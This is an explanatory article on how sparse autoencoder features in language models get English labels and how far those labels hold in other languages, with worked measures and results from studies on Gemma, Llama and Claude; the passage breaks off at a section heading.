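# Do English explanations of sparse autoencoder features hold in other languages?

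## How a sparse autoencoder feature gets its English label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a large language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. At first, a feature is identified only by its position in the dictionary. To label it, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which the feature is strongest and writes a short description of what they share, such as "Olympic athletes" or "diseases and conditions". Researchers rely on these labels to find features, audit models and steer what models write.

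Feature labels are normally written in English and often based on English texts, but the models work in many languages. You can't tell from the label alone whether a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" also fires on a Serbian sentence about an Olympic athlete, or whether it means the same thing there. The answer depends partly on how people build SAEs and label their features.

### Layers and the residual stream

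A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it.

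That running vector is the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones; any single attention or MLP part usually contributes only a small fraction of it. So many SAEs are trained on the residual stream because any information about a token that the model passes on to later layers has to be in it.

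Most individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they respond to a mix of unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this with a hypothesis called superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, the meaningful units are directions in the space of neuron activity, which researchers then have to find.

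### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

An SAE searches for such directions. Its encoder takes the activity vector **x** at one token, with *n* numbers in it, and computes *M* feature activations, where *M* is much larger than *n*:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

Its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from those activations:

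$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each feature has one row of the encoder matrix. Multiplying that row by **x** gives a single number, which is high when **x** points the same way as the row, and the bias term shifts it up or down. The function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. Each feature also has one column of the decoder matrix, which is its direction. The rebuilt vector is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, where *n* is 4,096. Their smaller dictionaries hold about 32,000 features, of which around 50, or roughly one in 650, are active on a given token.

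Training adjusts the matrices until the rebuilt vector is close to the original while few features are active. Lieberum and colleagues minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

where the first term is the squared error, the second counts the active features, and λ sets the price of each one. Earlier SAEs, Bricken and colleagues' among them, used a plain ReLU for σ, which only removes negative values, and put the price on the total size of the activations (an L1 penalty).

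Newer SAEs mostly enforce sparsity in one of two ways. JumpReLU gives each feature *i* its own learned threshold θ:

$$\sigma(z_i) = z_i \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a feature's threshold is 2. An input of 2.1 passes unchanged, but an input of 1.9 becomes zero, so a small drop in strength can switch a feature off. TopK, the other rule, keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can be zero just because others are stronger on that token. To remove this dependence, He et al. trained with TopK and then replaced it with a threshold, chosen so that *k* features fire per token on average across the training text. With either kind of threshold, a feature "fires" when it exceeds a value that was set using a particular body of text.

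Nothing in this training involves words. A feature is identified by its number within a given SAE at a given layer, and the same number at another layer is a different feature. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) lists feature 4327 at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, which Claude Sonnet labeled "Olympic athletes" and Gemini Flash Lite labeled "Olympic athletes and comebacks". Lieberum and colleagues' release alone contains more than 30 million features, many of them probably overlapping, and no team of people could read through them all.

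### From a text corpus to a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the automatic procedure, originally for neurons. GPT-4 received passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text, and the correlation between predicted and true values was the explanation's score. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 of GPT-2's neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. A little over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

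*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, with their explanations scoring significantly higher. The paper's open-source pipeline, Delphi, is a complete example of the modern procedure.

The first step is to run a corpus through the model and record where each feature fires. The corpus is a sample of 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, an open dataset for training language models, cut into stretches of 256 tokens. The sample has to be large because features fire rarely. For example, a typical-looking feature in the public directory Neuronpedia, labeled "documentation links and related topics", fires on 0.006% of tokens, which would be about 600 tokens in a sample this size.

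Next they pick examples and show them to an explainer, in their case Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. It receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the tokens that activate the feature marked and their activation strengths listed. In the paper's illustration, the excerpts include phrases about returning, retreating, circling back and regression, all in English. The explainer's label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

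The last step tests the label on other passages from the sample. Paulo and colleagues have a second model, the scorer, use only the label to predict which passages make the feature fire. In *detection*, the scorer classifies whole passages. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. For each feature they used 100 passages on which it fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it does not. They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by the older simulation method of Bills and colleagues (0.60) and detection (0.59).

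The new tests are also far cheaper, which made it practical to label features by the million. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, put the cost of labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for prior methods.

Other teams use shorter versions. For *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor suite announced in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), McDougall, Conmy et al. (2025) showed a model some sequences on which a feature fires and some on which it does not, and asked for an explanation. The model then used the explanation to sort a shuffled list of sequences. He et al. sent the 20 strongest contexts of each feature to GPT-4o, which wrote a description and graded the clarity of the pattern from 1 to 5. That grade measures how alike the strongest examples are, not whether the description predicts anything on new text. He et al. also checked some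 features by hand and found about 10% of them uninterpretable.

Most people encounter these labels on Neuronpedia, which its *Introduction* describes as an open-source platform and public database of features, activations and explanations. Users can search more than 50 million entries, either by running a text through a model or by looking for explanations with similar wording. When they search by explanation, the label determines which features they see. In *np_max-act*, one of several labeling methods on the site, the explainer receives the strongest token and the 24 tokens around it, for the top examples only, and is asked to answer concisely. A variant, *np_max-act-logits*, adds the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. The site's operators acknowledge on their blog, *The Residual Stream*, that automatic labeling often fails to describe a feature accurately.

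### The text an SAE learns from

English can influence an SAE's features through its training text, before anyone writes a label. An SAE has a limited dictionary and its training penalizes every active feature, so it tends to learn directions that often help reconstruct the model's activity on that text. Representing a pattern that rarely occurs there does little to reduce the loss. In an extreme case, a commenter on a forum post about SAEs reports that their team trained an SAE only on chess data, with a model fine-tuned on chess, and found only chess features. This is an anecdote, but it fits what one would expect from the loss function.

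What did the widely used SAEs learn from? Their documentation answers the question unevenly.

| SAEs | Training text | What the document states about its languages | Text behind the documented labels or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1 | "Predominantly English" | RedPajama-v2, for the Gemma 2 9B labels by Paulo and colleagues |
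| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Text from the pretraining distribution of Gemma 3; for chat models, user prompts from OASST1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M with responses from the Gemma models | No breakdown | The pretraining distribution of Gemma 3, for the paper's own scores |
| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | SlimPajama, a mix of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange | No breakdown | Held-out text from the same distribution, for the paper's own scores |

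Only the first row includes a statement about language. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much worse the model predicted the next token when they replaced its real activity with the SAE's reconstruction. They tested several subsets of the Pile, a public text collection. The SAEs did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. The researchers conjecture that the mostly English training text caused the poor result on Europarl.

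The conjecture is reasonable, but the comparison cannot confirm it, because Europarl differs from the other subsets in more than language. Worse overall reconstruction also does not show which features failed, or whether any labeled feature did. The comparison does show that an SAE can be less faithful on one kind of text than on another while its labels stay the same.

The situation is less clear for Gemma Scope 2. Gemma 3's pretraining mix may well contain more non-English text than Gemma 1's, but McDougall and colleagues give no figures, so readers can't tell from their paper how much Serbian or Swahili the SAEs processed.

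### The text searched for examples

The corpus that supplies the examples can differ from the one the SAE was trained on, and the choice affects the labels. When Paulo and colleagues ran their 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 through a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With a part of the Pile, which they consider closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A feature that never fires on the corpus has no examples, so it gets no label. A feature that fires on both English and Serbian will be labeled from its English examples alone if the corpus contains no Serbian.

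Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored about equally well whether or not the examples came from the SAE's training dataset. This offers some reassurance that choosing between similar corpora doesn't much affect the scores. It has little bearing on language, because they describe their sample only as a mix resembling Llama 1's pretraining corpus and don't say which languages it contains.

Even a corpus with many languages would supply few examples in most of them. According to figures Karne cites from Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages, English is the main language of 40 to 45% of pages, no other language exceeds about 7%, and Serbian has between 0.2 and 0.27%. If a corpus had exactly that mix and a feature fired equally strongly on its concept in every language, the feature's 20 strongest examples would include eight or nine in English and, on average, 0.05 in Serbian,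 or one Serbian passage for every 20 features the explainer labeled.

The search corpus for the labels that most people use is undocumented. Neuronpedia's introduction and its descriptions of the two labeling methods don't name one. These labels plausibly come mainly from English passages, but that is an inference from the make-up of web text and from the labels' wording. The wording alone is weak evidence, because an English label can leave out a feature's connection to another language. For example, the "documentation links" feature promotes output tokens that include the Chinese word for "concept" as well as "Introduction" and "Installation", but its English label doesn't indicate a second language.

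### Only the strongest examples

Critics of sampling from the top of the activation range have raised objections unrelated to language, but these objections apply especially strongly to translations.

The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They found it in an SAE with about 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. To check the label, the team had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the description for roughly 1,000 activations, and the strong activations all matched well.

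*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by a researcher whose own team had trained SAEs, uses the same graph to argue that the feature's name usually doesn't fit. According to Anthropic's own ratings, a typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. The name fits only at very high activations, which the post puts at less than 10% of the total, a rough estimate made by eye from the published plot. Templeton and colleagues had picked this feature as one with a straightforward interpretation, so there is no reason to expect a randomly chosen feature to do better.

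According to the post, a feature's name is good enough for pushing the feature far above its normal range to make the model talk about bridges. It is not good enough for triggering an alarm whenever a "code error" feature fires, because most alarms would be false, and a higher cutoff would miss real errors.

A former co-author of the post's writer objected in the comments that the share of activations that fit a label should be weighted by their size, because removing a feature's small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing its large ones. The bridge label would score better by that measure. The commenter granted that the small activations still affect the model's predictions, and that a label which ignores them leaves part of the feature unexplained.

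Paulo and colleagues used a test set of more than 500 features to compare labels written from the strongest examples with labels written from examples sampled across the whole range of activation strengths. Labels based on the strongest examples were more specific and better for ruling out passages on which the feature does not fire. They were worse for recognizing passages on which it fires weakly, and their accuracy fell faster as activation weakened. However, sampling evenly from every part of the range can produce a label too broad to be informative.

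A stricter sparsity rule may not solve the problem, because labels did worse on weak activations even in the sparser SAEs that Paulo and colleagues tested. Those SAEs had fewer than 60 features active on an average token, compared with up to 300 in Templeton and colleagues' SAE, which used a plain ReLU. TopK and JumpReLU are designed to remove weak activations altogether, as noted by He and colleagues, who also list their reliance on top activations as a limitation of their evaluation.

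In an invented example, a bridge feature reaches an activation of 10 on English sentences about the Golden Gate and 4 on their Serbian translations. The Serbian sentences will never be among the 20 strongest passages, however many of them the corpus contains, so a multilingual corpus doesn't help if the explainer receives only those passages. The label is also least reliable in this part of the activation range. An activation of 4 might come from the bridge in Serbian or from another monument in English, and a user can't tell which from the label.

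### The explainer and the score

The explainer's instructions push it toward a short, general statement. Paulo and colleagues prompted it to describe concisely what the examples have in common and added that it need not mention uninformative ones. Neuronpedia's method also requires a brief label. These instructions are sensible if the aim is a readable label, but they give the explainer little reason to mention language. If 38 of 40 passages are in English and two are in Russian, it has no particular reason to record that, and if all 40 are in English, it has even less reason to write "Olympic athletes, in English text". The label then names a topic without limiting the language, although the explainer received no evidence about other languages.

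A stronger explainer would probably not change this. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to labels written by a person. Both models and the person worked from the same kind of evidence.

Scoring is meant to catch labels that are too broad, and it often does within the scoring text. But for the SAE suites in the table, that text comes either from the same distribution as the SAE's training text or from the sample that supplied the examples. Suppose a feature activates only on English passages about Olympic athletes but is labeled "Olympic athletes". Scoring can reveal the error only if the passages on which the feature doesn't activate include one about Olympic athletes in another language. A hundred non-activating passages drawn from mostly English text will almost never include one, so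 the label can get a near-perfect score even though it is wrong for every language but English.

OpenAI warned in 2023 that its explanations only describe correlations, so even one with a high score could do very poorly on text unlike the text it came from. Bricken and colleagues set a stricter standard the same year, saying that a good description of a feature should make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including artificial or unusual texts written to test the hypothesis. Translations fit that requirement well because they change a text's form but keep its content. Yet according to Karne, every evaluation of automatic labels up to 2026 had used only one language.

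Anyone can try the experiment by hand on a single feature. According to Neuronpedia's launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, a feature's strongest examples can mislead, so the site lets users test the feature on their own sentence in any language.

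## What a label predicts about a translation and how to test it

Feature 12470 at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B has the label "airport". Karne tested it on a sentence about Timbuktu that ends by mentioning the town's airport. The feature fired on the English and Russian versions and on the Serbian version in Latin script, but not on the same Serbian words in Cyrillic. Whether this counts against the label depends on what a reader should expect from the label "airport".

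### Coverage, selectivity and effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out an answer for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They read an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all the texts that fit it and on no others. If *C* is the set of fitting texts and *a*(*q*) is the activation on text *q*, the claim is

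$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in C$$

If an English label also holds in Serbian, a feature labeled "airport" should fire on Serbian sentences about airports (coverage) and not on Serbian sentences about anything else (selectivity).

Huang and colleagues tested coverage by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and write a sentence around each. They tested selectivity by searching a large corpus for phrases that activate the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits the explanation. They ran both tests on 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's evaluation. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the fitting phrases, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fit their explanations. Neither test involved translation, so a high-scoring explanation can often fail even when the language stays the same.

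A label also suggests that the feature influences the model's output in the same way in both languages (effect). Observing when the feature fires can't test this, because the model may not use the feature. Huang and colleagues therefore changed neurons' values and checked the output. In their example, the model is given "The year after 2023 is", but one neuron's value is replaced with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations were no better at producing the expected change than neurons chosen at random.

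A feature's effect on the model's output needs its own test in every language, separate from any test of what activates the feature. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 features in each of two models that recurred across several combinations of languages, but only one per model had a consistent effect on translation. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9B feature that makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it.

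A test needs to measure selectivity as well as coverage, because coverage only detects when a feature fails to activate on the labeled concept, not when it activates on other things. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that activates on pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it activates on the first three. The label "dog" has perfect coverage, because the neuron activates on every dog, but one of its three activations is on a cat. The label "animal" has perfect selectivity, because every activation is on an animal, but the neuron activates on only half of the animals. Only "pet" does well on both. The same paper checked whether 18 measures drop when a correct label becomes too narrow or too broad. Five passed, including Jaccard overlap between the neuron's activations and the labeled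 concept, but coverage and selectivity each failed when used alone.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluation tool that scores a label in four ways, one of which tests whether increasing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept. The paper gives the example of a feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". The feature's strong activations fit the label, but sentences written from the label don't activate it well. A Serbian translator would probably replace the idiom with one that doesn't mention a belt. The feature might then not activate, and nobody could guess why from its label.

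These papers don't all use "precision" and "recall" in the same way. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of firing, so they call coverage "precision" and selectivity "recall". Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of the concept, so they use the two words the other way round. The "specificity" that Templeton and colleagues measured for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is selectivity, as a commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out, so it doesn't show how many mentions of the bridge the feature misses.

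### Four measures

Take a pool *P* of pairs, each made up of a feature *i* and a sentence *s* on which it should fire. Let *s<sub>c</sub>* be version *c* of the sentence, such as its Serbian translation, and *F*(*s<sub>c</sub>*) its active set, meaning all the features that fire on it at a given layer. Karne's miss rate is the share of pairs in which the feature does not fire:

$$\text{Miss}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\left(i \notin F(s_c)\right)$$

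The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement after it is true and 0 if it is false. Coverage is one minus the miss rate.

The false-firing rate uses an unrelated sentence *u* in the same language and counts how often the feature fires anyway:

$$\text{False}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,u)}\mathbf{1}\left(i \in F(u_c)\right)$$

Karne reports the complement of the false-firing rate, which is the miss rate on random sentences. For example, a 95% miss rate on unrelated Serbian sentences means a 5% false-firing rate.

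Relative mean activation compares strengths instead of counting cases:

$$R(c) = \frac{\text{mean of } a_i(s_c)}{\text{mean of } a_i(s_{\text{English}})}$$

*Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) uses a similar measure, the percentage by which mean activation in one group of languages falls below that in another. A ratio of 0.5 can mean that the feature fires at half strength on every translation, or that it fires at full strength on half of them and not at all on the rest. The miss rate distinguishes these two cases.

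Jaccard overlap compares two texts' whole active sets:

$$J(s,s') = \frac{|F(s)\cap F(s')|}{|F(s)\cup F(s')|}$$

Jaccard overlap is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. If two sentences each activate 22 features and share 11, the overlap is 11/33, or one third, although each sentence shares half of its features with the other. The calculation doesn't involve labels, so it can't confirm or refute any of them.

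Overlap also depends on how much text the model has already processed. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, compared English paragraphs with their French versions and found that overlap was usually higher for the last sentence than for the first. For unrelated paragraphs, it was lower. They think the model builds up a fuller understanding as it processes more text, though they present the result as preliminary. A fair comparison should therefore use texts of similar length and measure overlap at the same point in each.

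### The controls

Interpreting a feature's miss rate on Serbian text requires knowing its miss rate on comparable English text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a Neuronpedia feature whose label describes web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the feature, because it responds to the Dart programming language. A tester who had written only Serbian texts from the label might have attributed the misses to the language instead of the inaccurate label.

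Some features are unreliable even on text that closely resembles their examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures.

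The English control should match the way the tester obtained the Serbian text. If a model wrote the Serbian sentences from the label, it should write the English ones the same way. If the Serbian sentences are translations of English sentences that activated the feature, the control should be a paraphrase of each English sentence. The paraphrases show how often rewording alone stops the feature from activating.

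Unrelated sentences in the target language are the control for false firing, because they reveal features that respond to Serbian text whatever it is about. Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and script, with lengths differing by at most three words. Jaccard overlap needs the same baseline, because even unrelated sentences share some features.

Testing a paraphrase can't reveal that the label was wrong about the original English sentence. One of Karne's features, labeled "historical events", activated on an English sentence about a photographer who was taken to a hospital and died there, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. It is debatable whether the sentence describes a historical event. If it doesn't, the feature was responding to something else in the English, and its inactivity on the Serbian version isn't a failure to detect historical events.

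Someone therefore has to check that the labeled concept is present. Karne did this for 60 misses and found the concept at least partly present in 58% of them, but only one person judged the texts, and that person could see the layer and script. Tian and colleagues used a stricter procedure. Their raters didn't know where each text came from, and the researchers mixed in real examples and texts written for other features to check the raters' judgment.

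### An invented example

Suppose a feature labeled "airport" fires on 100 English sentences. A tester collects an English paraphrase and a Serbian translation of each, as well as 100 unrelated Serbian sentences. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Fires on | Rate | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 English sentences | 100 | 0% missed | Nothing about reliability, because the tester chose sentences on which the feature fires |
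| 100 English paraphrases | 93 | 7% missed | Rewording sometimes silences the feature |
| 100 Serbian translations | 70 | 30% missed | The feature misses translations more often than paraphrases, by 23 percentage points |
| 100 unrelated Serbian sentences | 5 | 5% false firing | The feature isn't simply responding to Serbian |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 100 sentences of each kind. The 95% confidence interval for the feature's firing rate is about 86% to 97% on paraphrases and 60% to 78% on translations. The tester didn't try unrelated English sentences, so the table doesn't show whether the feature is less selective in Serbian than in English. It also doesn't show the feature's effect on the output.

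A second feature might also fire on 70 of the translations, but on 68 of the unrelated sentences as well. Its miss rate is 30%, the same as the first feature's, yet its firing is almost no evidence that a Serbian sentence is about airports. A third feature that fires on every Serbian sentence is useless for telling which ones are about airports, but its miss rate is zero, so it would look like the best of the three if the tester published only miss rates.

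Even the first feature's 5% false-firing rate can be a problem in practice. Suppose one Serbian sentence in 100 is about airports. Among 10,000 sentences, the feature would fire on 70 of the 100 about airports and on 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 12% of the sentences it fired on would be about airports. In the tester's balanced sample, 70 out of 75 were, or 93%. Because selectivity depends on how common the concept is, it is safer to report the false-firing rate and let readers apply it to their own texts.

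Suppose a Serbian speaker reads all 100 translations and finds no airport in 12 of the 30 misses and 8 of the 70 hits. That leaves 80 sentences about airports, of which the feature missed 18, so the miss rate falls from 30% to 22.5%. The tester would have to drop the same 20 sentences from the paraphrase figure before comparing the two. The correction requires checking the hits too. Karne checked only misses, so nobody can calculate a corrected miss rate from that check.

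### Choices that change the result

**Which token to read.** Karne reads the active set at the last token of each sentence, where the model has already processed the rest. A feature that fires on the word "airport" in mid-sentence but is inactive at the last token counts as silent. Huang and colleagues instead took the highest activation on any token of the phrase they were testing. Reading every token can only lower the miss rate and raise false firing. It also gives a feature more chances to fire in some languages than in others, because sentence lengths in tokens differ. Karne's sentences average 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. When Karne took each feature's maximum over the sentence, Jaccard overlap came close to 1 and no longer separated related sentences from unrelated ones.

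**Firing or strength.** Paulo and colleagues defend a yes-or-no test by arguing that a feature is at zero on nearly all text, so knowing when it fires accounts for most of its variation. But such a test ignores differences among the texts that do activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with 80 synthetic features and two explanations for each. Both explanations identify the same texts as active but differ on which ones activate the feature more strongly, so a yes-or-no test can't tell which explanation is right. Likewise, a feature that fires at half strength on every Serbian sentence gets a full coverage score.

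At layer 31, the median active feature in Karne's data was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a drop of about 40% would turn it into a miss. Studies of the same SAEs can also differ in what counts as firing. Karne used the Llama Scope SAEs with a threshold, whereas *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes them in their TopK form. *Language Defaults Before Content* also warns that anything an SAE fails to reconstruct won't show up in its features. A miss is therefore evidence about a feature, and the model may still represent the airport in some other way.

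Choosing English sentences because a feature fired on them can create a false gap between languages. Suppose a feature fires on a random 80% of airport sentences in both English and Serbian. A tester who keeps only the English sentences on which it fired, then translates them, will record 100% for English and 80% for Serbian, a 20-point gap even though the feature fires equally often in both languages. Comparing the translations with English paraphrases corrects for this if the feature also fires on 80% of the paraphrases. In practice the correction is incomplete, because a paraphrase usually keeps more of the original's words than a translation does, and one of those words may have made the feature fire.

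Karne's test required a feature to fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. This can exaggerate the gap between Serbian and the other two languages, so Karne treats its size as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is safer because neither was used in the selection. A tester could avoid this bias by choosing sentences by subject before looking at any activations, or estimate it by selecting cases where the feature fires on Serbian and counting how often it fails to fire on English.

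Choosing phrases that strongly activate a feature makes the bias worse. Sin and colleagues started from English phrases that activated a feature at more than 80% of its maximum, so almost any other text, including most English text about the same thing, would activate it less. They compared groups of languages, which removes part of this bias, but had no English paraphrases to measure the rest.

The same study cut each phrase to the token with the strongest activation and three tokens on either side, then translated it by machine, which gave the translation system little context. The paper acknowledges that translation errors may bias the results, particularly for languages with less training data. A mistranslated phrase would produce the same weaker activation that the study attributes to the model.

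Karne's original sentences come from professional translators, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced the Serbian paraphrases by translating English ones. Native speakers accepted 71% of these unchanged, compared with 96% of the English paraphrases, and corrected the rest. A Serbian original and its paraphrase therefore differ in translator as well as wording. If machine translation follows English phrasing more closely than a professional would, it could also make features look more reliable than they are on text that Serbian speakers write themselves.

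## How much of the active feature set survives translation

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet are multilingual, meaning that they respond to the same concept across languages. This gave researchers a reason to expect that English labels would hold in other languages. Anthropic's summary of the paper is similarly broad, describing features for cities, people, chemical elements and scientific fields that respond to an entity's name or description "in many languages".

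### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the detailed example. The team took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses so that the English name couldn't activate the feature. The feature fired strongly on all six sentences, and in each one its average activation was the highest of any feature in the SAE.

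The result is convincing for this one feature because the six sentences name the bridge in different ways. The Russian and Vietnamese names translate "Golden Gate", while the Greek one imitates its English sound. The activations were also strong, and this feature's name fits strong activations best.

However, the first sentence of an encyclopedia article is an easy test, because it names the bridge and then describes it. Templeton and colleagues don't report how the feature responds to passing mentions of the bridge in those languages. They chose this feature for its clear meaning, and they don't report how many other features respond to their own concepts in a second language, or how often. They had trouble measuring how reliably any feature fires on text that fits its label, partly because such text is hard to generate without bias, and left the problem to future work.

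### Overlap in a later Claude model

A year later, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much whole sets of features are shared between languages. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers. They had Claude translate paragraphs on a range of topics into French and Chinese, recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version, and calculated the Jaccard overlap for each pair of languages at each layer. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

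The middle layers shared the most features across languages, and the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Anthropic reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features that a smaller model did. The difference was especially large between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different writing system.

English and Chinese differ in script, vocabulary and grammar all at once, so this comparison can't show which difference causes the most features to be lost. To find out, a researcher needs texts that differ in only one of these ways.

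### Changing one thing at a time

Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without losing anything. Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a benchmark of professional translations. About 100 each came from news articles, children's books and travel guides. The benchmark supplied the Russian and Serbian Cyrillic translations, and a program converted the Serbian into Latin script.

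Each sentence exists in four versions. Every version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts in total. An automatic check rejected any paraphrase whose meaning differed too much from the original. Native speakers reviewed the rest, and their median correction was one to three words.

Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of the 16,384 features in each layer's SAE fired on the last token. At layer 31, a text activated about 22 features on average. The table gives the mean overlap across all 62 layers. Its last column converts each overlap into a number of shared features, assuming each text activates exactly 22.

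| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

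By this rough conversion, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about 12 features, compared with five for unrelated sentences, so their common meaning accounts for about seven. Two sets of 22 features drawn at random from 16,384 would share almost none, so the other five are probably features that fire at the end of many different sentences. Some may respond to punctuation, since the last token of most of these sentences is presumably a full stop in every language.

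The two Serbian versions differ only in alphabet, yet each activates about three features that the other doesn't. You couldn't predict these differences from labels that describe only a topic.

The overlap between English and Russian drops in the first layer or two, climbs to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declines. At the peak, the two texts share about 16 of 22 features, almost as many as an English sentence shares with its English paraphrase. The averages in the table are lower because they include the late layers, where much less survives.

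Overlap between the two scripts also falls sharply near the output, and overlap between Serbian and Russian declines through the second half of the network. Karne suggests that later layers specialize in producing the next token, which has to be in a particular language and script, but doesn't consider the evidence conclusive. Lindsey and colleagues' results for Claude fit this explanation, as does *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which changed a model's output language by altering a small set of frequently active language features in its final layers.

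Karne never compares an English text with its direct translation. The Russian paraphrase is a translation of the English paraphrase, so it differs from the English original in wording as well as language. Since rewording alone lowers the overlap to 0.63, the overlap for a direct translation would probably be somewhat higher than 0.39. The Serbian set comparisons include no English text. The 0.50 overlap for a change of language comes from two related Slavic languages written in the same alphabet, and a more distant pair might well overlap less.

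### How well the pattern holds up

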